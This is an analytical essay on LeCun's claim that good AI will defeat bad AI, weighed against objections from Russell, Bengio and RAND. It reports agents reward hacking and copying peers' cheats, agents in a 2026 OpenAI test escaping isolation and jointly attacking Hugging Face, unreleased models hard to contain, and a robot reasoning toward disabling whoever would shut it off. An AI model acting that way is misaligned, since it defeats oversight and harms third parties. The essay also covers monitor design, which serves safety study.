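# Yann LeCun's argument that good AI will defeat bad AI

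## What LeCun claims and what the argument assumes

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for research on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies most current AI. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta for years and is now executive chairman of a startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University.

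Hinton and Bengio both now warn that advanced AI could threaten human survival. LeCun disagrees, for several reasons. One is that well-meaning people would have their own AIs to counter a dangerous one. Because well-meaning people are more numerous and better funded than malicious people, he argues, their AIs would win.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. LeCun dislikes the term because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized, and he says people who use it really mean human-level AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day equal humans in every domain.

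Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. This is difficult partly because people rarely manage to state everything they want. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. An instrumental goal is one that an agent adopts because it serves another goal. The standard example is staying switched on, because a machine that is off cannot finish any task.

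A rogue AI pursues harmful goals outside human control, either by accident or because somebody gave it those goals. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI that obeys them. To show how easily this could happen, Swoboda and colleagues cite research in which a system for designing medicines proved able to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead. The physicist Max Tegmark pointed out in an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub (2023) that aligning an AI with its owner's wishes does nothing to prevent misuse, because an AI that always obeys will also obey a mass murderer.

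### From a joke to a police force

LeCun posted the argument on Facebook in early 2016, between mock computer tags that read "not being really serious". *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post in full. LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He argued that engineers know how to build machines that are superhuman at one thing, such as a $30 toy that wins at chess, but don't know how to build an AGI. Even then, only an AGI designed to be malevolent and unstoppable could take over the world. If someone did build one, he wrote, others would only have to build a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". Given equal computing resources, he expected the narrow AI to win because it would devote everything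 to that goal, while the AGI would have to spend part of its resources on conquest.

Luke Muehlhauser had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He took the tags to cover the narrow-AI remedy and did not address it, objecting instead to the word "malevolent". He replied that nobody he knew of feared a malevolent AI, and that the worry was about instrumental goals that happen to harm people. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a related mechanism. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective gives it no reason not to. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be terrible.

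This matters for LeCun's remedy even though Muehlhauser chose not to discuss it. A malevolent AGI requires a villain with very rare skills, but an AGI can end up with a badly specified objective through the ordinary mistakes that well-meaning people make all the time. The dangerous machine may well come from the majority's own laboratories.

By September 2019 LeCun was making the argument without joke tags. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an opinion piece arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell and Bengio discussed it with them in a long Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell objected that even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. LeCun answered with five points. Four concerned the robot itself: it would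 have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, its designers would put safeguards into its objective, they could add more later, and it would remain vulnerable to physical attack. The fifth was the hunter from 2016, a second machine "designed solely to neutralize an evil super-intelligent machine". LeCun wrote that, given similar computing resources, the second machine "will win every time".

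LeCun listed this machine among the "escalating solutions" for "the unlikely event that these safeguards somehow fail".

Summing up the exchange, Bengio described the proposal as defensive military robots. LeCun corrected him, saying the defending AIs would be "akin to the police, to law enforcement", with jurisdiction over "strictly AI systems, not humans". This changes the proposal, because a police force already exists when a threat appears and deals with threats of any kind, while in LeCun's 2016 version somebody builds the defending AI after the hostile one has appeared. The limit on jurisdiction is meant to calm the fear that armed machines might turn on people, but it is only a rule, and Russell and Bengio were asking whether a powerful AI would keep to such rules.

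In June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In an interview for The Hub before the debate, Rudyard Griffiths asked LeCun about bad actors. LeCun said that this had been a legitimate concern since some proto-human first picked up a bone, and that people had always had countermeasures. He said well-meaning people would have more powerful AI than malicious people because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". His example was social media platforms' massive use of AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. This is a modest precedent, because a platform controls the system it moderates and can delete most of the posts it misses a day later without much lasting damage.

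The danger here is misuse, whereas in 2016 and 2019 it was a rogue machine. The defenders' advantage now comes from money and numbers rather than specialization. LeCun also kept the two dangers apart in the debate. According to the summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), he answered that the good guys will have superior AI when the concern was malicious actors, and that "we won't build AI that isn't safe" when it was rogue AI. Von Wendt openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, but the interview supports his account of the second answer. LeCun told Griffiths that if engineers cannot make such a system safe, they will simply not build it.

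That autumn he made a weaker claim on X. In posts collected on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, he writes that AI that helps malicious people also helps those defending against them, and that it is often "the best countermeasure" to disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks. Helping both sides doesn't necessarily give defenders an advantage. Many of the surrounding posts defend open-source AI, which he says increases safety and security. In one, he asks whether Skynet, the computer system that takes over in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source.

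LeCun gave the fullest of these statements in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He makes the argument three times in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Discussing catastrophe scenarios in general, he says that many different groups will build intelligent systems and that some will succeed in making theirs controllable and safe. If another group's system goes rogue, people can use the good ones against it, which he describes as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". This combines his 2019 police comparison with his 2023 point about numbers. When Fridman asks about an AI persuasive enough to control people's minds, LeCun replies that it would never reach them, because each person's own AI assistant would screen it out like spam. When Fridman asks whether he trusts humans with the technology, he grants that bad people will do bad things but denies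 that they will "have superior technology to the good people". He therefore expects a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI".

In June 2023 LeCun said that the good people would have more powerful AI. Nine months later he said only that the bad people would not have better AI. He was speaking off the cuff both times and perhaps meant nothing by the difference, but the second claim is weaker, since it would hold even if both sides had equally good AI.

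In 2026 he gave different reasons for reassurance. At a Brown University lecture in April, he said that almost none of the current AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that within five years people might at best be convinced they were on a good path toward human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In the same interview, he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to keep software from affecting anything outside (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). Days later in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to a Korean report on his visit (Park,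 2026), he said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule, because AI advances gradually and in many fields at once.

LeCun neither mentions nor retracts the idea of defending AIs in the reports from Brown and Seoul or in the conversation with Manyika, but his remark about sandboxes is relevant to it. In 2023 he had told The Hub that early systems would sit in a sandbox, where people could turn them off. A sandbox that leaks is a failed safeguard, and he proposed defending AIs for cases where safeguards fail.

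### Three versions and their place in his case

LeCun makes three different arguments without clearly separating them. The first is that a specialized AI built only to find and defeat a single rogue AI would succeed, even with no more computing power, because it has just one task. The second is that a well-funded majority's AIs would outmatch those of a malicious minority without any special design. The third is that a personal assistant could screen what reaches its user, and would need only to be as clever as whatever is trying to get past it. Each argument needs different evidence. The record of chess programs gives some support to the first and none to the second, and a good spam filter is little evidence that an AI could find and defeat an AGI.

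LeCun treats using good AI to defeat rogue AI as a last resort. He mainly argues that AIs will have no drive to dominate, because humans got that drive from evolving as a social species and engineers have no reason to build it in. He also expects developers to improve their systems step by step and correct the guardrails as faults appear, much as engineers took decades to make jet engines reliable. On this view, good AI would rarely be needed to stop a rogue one.

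Against misuse, the argument relies first on defending AIs, not guardrails, because a malicious owner has every reason to leave guardrails out or remove them. LeCun also told Fridman that a language model gives someone trying to make biological weapons little that a search engine and a library would not, and that the laboratory work is the hard part. But that claim was about the models of early 2024, and the good-AI argument has to cover far stronger ones.

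LeCun told Fridman that the concentration of power in a few companies with proprietary AI is "a much bigger danger than everything else". His remedy is open weights, which means that developers publish a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. The obvious objection is that terrorists could do so too, and the good-AI argument is a large part of his answer. The two positions are in some tension because publication gives both sides the same model. Any lead that well-meaning people keep must therefore come from what nobody can download, such as computing power, skilled staff and money.

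### The three premises

LeCun makes the argument in posts and interviews and does not list its assumptions. In outline it comes to this:

1. Defending AIs do what their owners want.
2. They are stronger than the harmful AIs.
3. Being stronger is enough to prevent catastrophe.

Therefore neither a rogue AI nor a misused one will cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the three premises together, and it needs each of them. If defending AIs do not do what their owners want, building more of them adds to the danger. If they are weaker than the attacking AIs, they lose. The remaining premise is easy to overlook because LeCun talks of winning, and defenders can win after the harm is already done. Police forces are far stronger than burglars, but burglaries still happen, and the comparison is comforting because a city survives them.

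Even if LeCun's argument succeeds, it covers only dangers in which there is somebody or something to defeat. Tegmark described to The Hub how humans could lose control of everything without any AI attacking them. Companies, armies and governments would keep handing over their decisions to AI because their rivals were doing so.

The three versions of the argument rely on its premises to different degrees. The specialist version depends most on the premise that defending AIs obey, because the specialist's owners would be releasing a machine that can destroy an AGI and trusting it to stop there. It also requires "stronger" to include an AI whose narrow purpose makes up for having no more computing power than its enemy.

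LeCun's argument about the well-funded majority depends mainly on its AI being stronger and on that strength making people safer. The majority has to turn its money and numbers into better AI and use that AI for defense, and the defense has to work before a small group with a weaker system does something irreversible. The argument also depends on AI being obedient, though LeCun says little about this when discussing bad people.

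The argument about the assistant depends least on the premise about strength, because the assistant only has to match the sender. It depends heavily on the assistant's obedience, because a person who sees only what the assistant lets through would have trouble noticing if it started working for someone else. The assistant also protects only against harm that has to pass through the user's attention, such as propaganda and scams, and not against harm such as a pathogen.

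## Whether the defending AIs would do what their owners want

LeCun proposed the defending AI for cases where another AI's safeguards have failed, but its own safeguards might fail too. People struggle to specify what they want and to check what a trained system has learned, and both difficulties apply to defending AIs. If nobody can reliably align a powerful AI, the plan to control one with another is circular, because the defending AI would itself have to be aligned. The plan may also make things worse if the defending AI goes wrong, because it will have been built to fight.

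This objection is weak when the threat is a malicious person directing an obedient AI. In that case alignment has worked, and well-meaning owners could presumably use the same methods. The objection is much stronger when an AI goes rogue by accident, because at least one developer has failed to align its AI and LeCun's argument requires that others have succeeded. In 2024 he said only that some would succeed. If accidents come from carelessness, careful developers will have reliable AIs to use against the rogue ones, but their AIs will probably have the same fault if the cause is something no developer yet understands.

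### Protector robots

Russell and Bengio raised this problem in the 2019 Facebook thread *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell used a toy problem about a robot that fetches coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct. Zador objected that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because people might retaliate or build "protector robots" whose only goal is to prevent other robots from killing humans. He presumed that these would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots.

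Zador was describing deterrence, whereas LeCun's hunter has to win a fight. Russell called the suggestion "frankly terrifying, although I suppose the NRA would approve". The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun lobby, holds that good people with guns are the answer to bad people with guns. Russell didn't elaborate, but Bengio took him to mean that people could end up worse off, because the defensive robots would carry weapons and could also be misaligned. Russell's toy problem shows how this might happen. A defensive robot can't protect anyone once it is switched off, so it has the same reason as the coffee robot, and better weapons, to disable anyone who tries to switch it off.

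Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, and that Russell was not because human survival was at stake. Suppose, using his figure, that the safeguards on an ordinary AI and on the defending AI each fail one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both happen together one time in a million, which is a strong reason to build defenders. If one misunderstanding about how to write objectives causes both, they happen together about one time in a thousand, and the defender adds almost no protection. The defender also creates a new danger, because it can go wrong even when there is no rogue AI to fight. LeCun's list of escalating solutions is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the failures are independent.

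Later in the thread, Bengio granted that people have more control over machines than over one another, since they can design and train a machine's objective. But he thought future systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to control them. LeCun replied that people could "also build similarly-powerful AI systems to set those objective functions", much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN).

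A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. For example, the generator might produce pictures of faces, which the discriminator learns to distinguish from real photographs. The generator uses the discriminator's output to make more convincing fakes, and the discriminator must then improve too. Nobody has to write down what makes a face look real. LeCun did not develop the comparison, but presumably he meant that one AI could learn to judge another's conduct and keep pace with it, so that people would not have to outwit the stronger system themselves.

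Bengio, a co-author of the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, answered that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. His example was actor-critic learning, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. Because the critic is biased, engineers use its estimate only as a baseline for the actual reward, rather than as the goal. Comparing the two makes learning steadier. He added that if a GAN's discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator settles on a single kind of output. In general, a system that optimizes hard against a fixed judge produces whatever the judge overrates.

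LeCun's judge could keep learning, but nobody has a supply of correct verdicts on what a superhuman AI ought to do that compares with the large supply of real photographs a GAN's discriminator learns from. Somebody also has to set the judge's own objective, which is the original problem again. LeCun thought the discussion was premature. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio thought it was not too early to start, though he was fairly relaxed and considered it reasonable to hope that people would learn to handle misalignment.

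### What Bengio accepts

Bengio was much more worried by June 2023, when he published his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue with an imaginary skeptic. He still accepts a good part of LeCun's idea there. He agrees that people could use AI to defend against misused or rogue AI, and that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help. But he says they must be safe first, and that this will take a massive increase in research. He would restrict access only to superhuman AIs that nobody has shown to be safe. He would also like neutral international organizations to build the strongest defenders, whereas LeCun wants as many people as possible to have AI. Bengio's agreement doesn't cover the scenario that worries him most, a sudden jump in one system's capability, because the other AIs would then no longer be of comparable intelligence.

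In July 2024 he answered the good-AI argument directly, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. The first flaw he names is that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to make an AGI behave morally. (The second concerns lethal first strikes.)

Bengio considers a company that gives its AI a main goal, G, and an approximate safety specification, S, probably in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G without violating any interpretation of S, everything works well. If it can't, it has to search for a way to do both, and is likely to find readings of S that respect its letter but violate its spirit. Bengio compares this to teams of lawyers looking for the most profitable course the law technically allows. The developers may not notice, because they design how the AI learns rather than what it does, and what it learns is opaque to them.

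A defending AI would routinely face the difficult case. Suppose its goal is to disable a rogue AI that has copied itself onto thousands of computers, some of them in hospitals, and its safety specification forbids harming people or damaging their property. The goal conflicts with the specification from the start, and the conflict gets worse as the rogue AI becomes more capable. LeCun's rule that the AI police have jurisdiction only over other AIs would be one more clause in that specification.

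### Scientist AI

Bengio has since proposed a kind of defender meant to avoid this problem. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he described a dilemma for developers who use monitors to check AI agents, which are AIs that pursue goals by taking actions. Powerful agents will eventually overpower weak monitors, but if developers use their most advanced agents as monitors, the monitors may deceive them. As he put it, "We can't have the prison guard be deceptive". He proposed using a predictor as the monitor instead, arguing that judging whether an action would harm people requires only a good prediction and that a predictor needs no goals of its own.

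He calls this predictor Scientist AI. His post *Introducing LawZero* (2025) announced a nonprofit to develop it and described its use as a guardrail. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and the guardrail would reject it if harm was likely. Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question to the next.

Bengio compares present AI systems to actors who learn to imitate people and then to please them. He wants to train a system to be more like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say. If somebody in a job interview says "I agree with you", the training data would record only that the person said it, because the statement may be a lie. The system would then look for the most probable explanation, including the possibility that the person just wants the job.

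LeCun's police AIs would go after hostile AIs, while Scientist AI would check an agent's planned actions and block some of them. If the design works, Scientist AI has no goals that could turn it against its owners. But it restrains only agents whose owners have installed it. A criminal would leave it out, and an AI that had escaped would no longer submit its plans for checking. Scientist AI could make LeCun's police more trustworthy by vetting their actions, but someone would still have to build the police.

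Bengio had already pointed out one weakness in the 2023 FAQ, where he wrote that anyone could put a goal-free system inside a program that queries it for ways to achieve a goal and then acts on the answers. Auto-GPT, an early agent, had done this with ChatGPT. His 2019 warning about learned judges also applies, because an agent searching for plans that pass the check will tend to find harmful ones that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. The talk and the launch post only describe a research plan, so they don't show how serious this problem would be in practice.

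### Guardrails in the objective

LeCun answers the circularity objection by proposing a different design for AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he agreed with critics that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are not controllable, saying "they're right". According to LeCun, such a model produces one word after another without planning its answer.

He wants to replace them with what he calls objective-driven AI. Its central part is a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. The system uses these predictions to choose the course of action that best satisfies its objective. Guardrails are terms in that objective. LeCun's examples are to obey humans, and not to obey them if that would hurt other humans. Since the system can produce an answer only by optimizing the objective, it has to take the guardrails into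 account every time.

He does not expect engineers to get the guardrails right on the first try. He told Fridman that there would be no single solution and no mathematical proof of safety, and called it "ridiculous" to think that getting it slightly wrong would kill everyone. He again compares this to the jet engine, which engineers made reliable without first discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He said that manufacturers have no separate turbojet safety group because a better engine is also a safer one. In 2019 he said that machines should be easier to correct than people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education can only influence people from outside.

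His example then was Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximizing clicks once it saw the side effects. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, since Facebook did make the mistake but could fix it because its software did nothing to stop anyone from changing the objective. Bengio worried that such mistakes would get harder to fix. Smarter systems can more easily exploit a badly written objective, and as they grow more powerful their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react.

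The turbojet comparison is weakest for the defending AIs. Engineers can run a jet engine on a test stand until it breaks, but they can't safely stage many battles with a powerful rogue AI to see how the defending AI behaves. The design also poses a difficulty, because a guardrail against hurting people works only if the system can recognize harm in the futures it predicts, and it would probably have to learn this from examples. LeCun said in 2019 that part of the objective must be trainable. The planner would then be optimizing against a learned estimate of harm, which Bengio had warned about.

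In June 2023 LeCun told The Hub that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. He said of his own solution that "we haven't built" it and "don't know if it works". He has since committed much more to it through AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still considers large language models a dead end.

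Tech Times describes May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle that supported the approach but also showed that current models "stay brittle". Outsiders may find further progress hard to follow. *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch article, includes AMI Labs among the companies that disclose little about their advances.

By LeCun's own account, then, current language models would be unreliable at policing other AIs. He can answer that they are also too limited to take over the world, so no policing is needed yet. That answer is consistent, but it means his first premise depends on a kind of machine still under development, while the available evidence comes from machines he would not choose for the job.

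### Whether AIs check one another

Some of that evidence concerns what AI agents do when other agents misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

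When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a shared file of their teammates' code. An automatic check had marked each submission in the file as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer played a role close to that of LeCun's police. It read every submission and let through only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated themselves, and nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". The reviewer and the workers were the same OpenAI model. This partly supports LeCun's argument, because a model that often cheats as a worker was strict as a reviewer, so a defender may not need better values than the AIs it watches. But catching the cheats did not stop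 them from spreading, because the rejected code stayed where other agents could copy it.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and some honest agents in each. After three rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating if the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the file did not label the cheat, but 82% did when it labeled the cheat as accepted. These results come from one kind of coding task, in which agents gamed a faulty test, and that is very different from attacking people. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

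In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them used the resulting message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research on cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a separate summary that the agents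 "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

LeCun expects good AIs to fight a rogue one, but in this case most of the bystanders joined the attackers. However, nobody had asked these agents to police other AIs, and many had the same motive to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Vaid's reviewer did have a policing job, but only because that was in its instructions. Neither case tested agents that developers had built and trained to catch other AIs, which might do much better or might fail in different ways.

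LeCun also expects the defending AIs to come from many different developers, while the agents in the July attack all ran at one company. Vaid found some support for the idea that variety helps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Anyone choosing a defending AI based on such tests could pick a different company's model depending on which test they read.

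## Whether good actors would have the stronger AI

A defending AI that does what its owners want can still lose. LeCun has given three reasons to expect it to win: a machine built for one task beats a general one, well-meaning people have more money, and no developer gets far ahead of the rest. Each reason needs its own evidence, and the third is in tension with the second, because if nobody gets far ahead, well-meaning people don't either.

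### A specialist against a generalist

LeCun wrote in 2019 that an AI hunting a rogue AI would win because "specialized machines always beat general ones" (*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*). According to the 2016 post that Muehlhauser reproduced, the hunter has the advantage because the rogue AI has to divide its computing power between conquest and defense, while the hunter doesn't.

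Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power. The rogue AI uses 60 for its own aims and 40 to protect itself, while the AI hunting it uses all 100 to attack. The hunter then has 2.5 times as much computing power for attack as the rogue AI has for defense, and it wins if computing power decides the fight.

But once the hunter attacks, the rogue AI could move its other 60 units to defense and make the sides even. That would still help people, because an AI that uses all its resources to survive has stopped taking over the world for the time being. The two uses also overlap, since any computer the rogue AI seizes for its own aims is another place to hide a copy of itself.

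The hunter has to find all those copies. If it has a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others, it will delete all 10 of 10 copies about 90% of the time, all 100 of 100 copies about 37% of the time, and all 1,000 of 1,000 copies about once in 23,000 attempts.

The good AI also has to be ready in time. In LeCun's 2016 version, nobody builds the hunter until the rogue AI has appeared. If the rogue AI doubles its computing power every week and keeps using 40% of it for defense, its defenses reach 100 units in a little over nine days. Its victims may need some of that time to work out what is attacking them. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organization RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One key need that emerged was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

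Finally, the budget treats a unit of computing power as equally useful to both sides. If the rogue AI's general skill makes each of its units worth 2.5 of the hunter's, its 40 units of defense equal the hunter's 100 units of attack.

LeCun's evidence for specialization was the $30 toy that wins at chess. Chess has fixed rules, and everything relevant is on the board. A rogue AI could write new software, hire people or imitate the owners of the AI hunting it, so the hunter would need broad skills even if its goal were narrow. The chess toy is evidence only for narrow skills. General systems have also become very good at specialized work. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been open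 for more than 150 years.

RAND has also studied something very close to LeCun's hunter. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 warheads, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. Another option is to shut down the Internet, which would at best contain the AI.

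The remaining option is to build AI specifically to fight the rogue AI, using one of two designs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would track down and delete the rogue AI.

Vermeer's hunter/killer needs advanced hacking skills, enough ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and reliable human control. Vermeer suspects that nobody could build one that is both capable enough and reliably controlled, because an AI without the rogue AI's independence might be unable to compete with it. In the toy budget, each guardrail makes the hunter's 100 units slightly less effective. A reader commenting on a 2023 Center for AI Safety newsletter likewise asked why anyone should expect a safe AI to stay ahead of a rogue one without such limits.

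Vermeer also offers a better argument for LeCun's side than specialization. A rogue AI might have to steal computing power from one device after another, fighting each device's defenses, while the hunter could have whole data centers. That might make up for the hunter's constraints. Vermeer therefore considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but calls them "highly speculative" and concludes that prevention is essential. This is much weaker support than LeCun's claim that the hunter "will win every time".

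### Whether a majority of resources is enough

Once the hunter's advantage comes from data centers, the argument is about who has more resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined a version of this idea in 2019, called the "strategy-stealing assumption". The name comes from a game theory argument that, in some games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then use that strategy.

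Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1%. People could split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could copy whatever the rogue AI does to gain influence. On average, the groups together would end up with 99% of the influence. They could do even better by cooperating to shut the rogue AI down.

This works only if people can copy the rogue AI's strategy, and they might not be able to. They need equally capable AIs that pursue what people want, but it is easier to train an AI toward a goal that is easy to check, such as making money, than toward a good future. It is also easier to coordinate around a simple goal. People need food and clean air to stay alive, and a rogue AI might not, which would let it use strategies that people can't. The contest is also not zero-sum, because a rogue AI could threaten to destroy things that people value, and carrying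 out the threat would hurt them even if the AI gained nothing.

The majority in LeCun's argument must also choose to use its resources for defense. If it has 99 units and devotes 1% of them to defense, it has 0.99 units against an attacker who has one unit and uses all of it to attack. Companies build AI mainly to sell it, and some employees of the leading companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

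Well-meaning people may also disagree about what defense requires. In the summer of 2026, the White House flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The dispute led to export controls that took two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Both sides could claim to be protecting the public, but meanwhile anyone relying on the models for defense had to do without them.

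LeCun's point about money is still strong when applied to ordinary criminals, who can't afford to train a leading model. He also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that governments and armed forces are "way behind" industry in AI, which would make a hostile state unlikely to take the lead. The point about money is much weaker when applied to an AI that goes rogue by accident at a leading company, because that AI was built with the majority's money.

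### Whether anyone gets far ahead

Fridman asked LeCun whether one country might make a breakthrough first, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. LeCun said no, because AI progresses continuously and breakthroughs spread very quickly. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He said others reproduced it within three months without particularly detailed information. Knowing that something is possible persuades people it is worth the investment, and engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

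Ideas about AI spread quickly, which is a good reason to doubt that a single AI will face a world with no comparable systems. But the same ideas also reach malicious people. LeCun's claims are compatible only if the good side's lead is small enough that nobody can take over and durable enough that attackers never catch up.

Published figures from late 2026 roughly match that description. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on an index of general capability, with Google's best model and another Anthropic model tied just behind them. On December 3, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026). The lag was longer in cybersecurity, where the best open model scored about as well as the best closed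 ones had six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

The advantage of being a few months ahead depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones and finds that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every month instead, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long. With progress that fast, followers could be far behind even if breakthroughs spread as quickly as LeCun says.

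Bengio fears a jump of this kind. In a scenario from his 2023 FAQ, somebody improves the algorithms and scales up the improvement with the huge training sets and computing power that companies already have. The result could be far more intelligent than people or any other AI. Its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands", so he wants a committee, rather than one person, to decide what to ask it in the first tests. LeCun can answer that others would soon reproduce the improvement. But AlphaGo could only play Go during its three-month lead, whereas Bengio worries about a system that could use that time to build an even smarter one.

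In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun again dismissed sudden jumps, saying that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. According to Park, he made exceptions for mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions here, because much of AI research is mathematics and software.

The published figures also leave out models that companies have not released. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. In November, Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

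This partly supports LeCun's argument. Large companies with reputations to protect have the strongest AI, and criminals don't. The gap between the best AI and the best AI a terrorist can download must also be wider than Raschka's 93 days.

However, a model that its makers struggle to control is poorly suited to defense, so good actors' lead may consist of models they can't safely use. Those models may also be the source of the danger. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. In that case, a well-meaning company had the stronger AI, and that AI carried out the attack. Hugging Face presumably had nothing better than released models to defend itself with.

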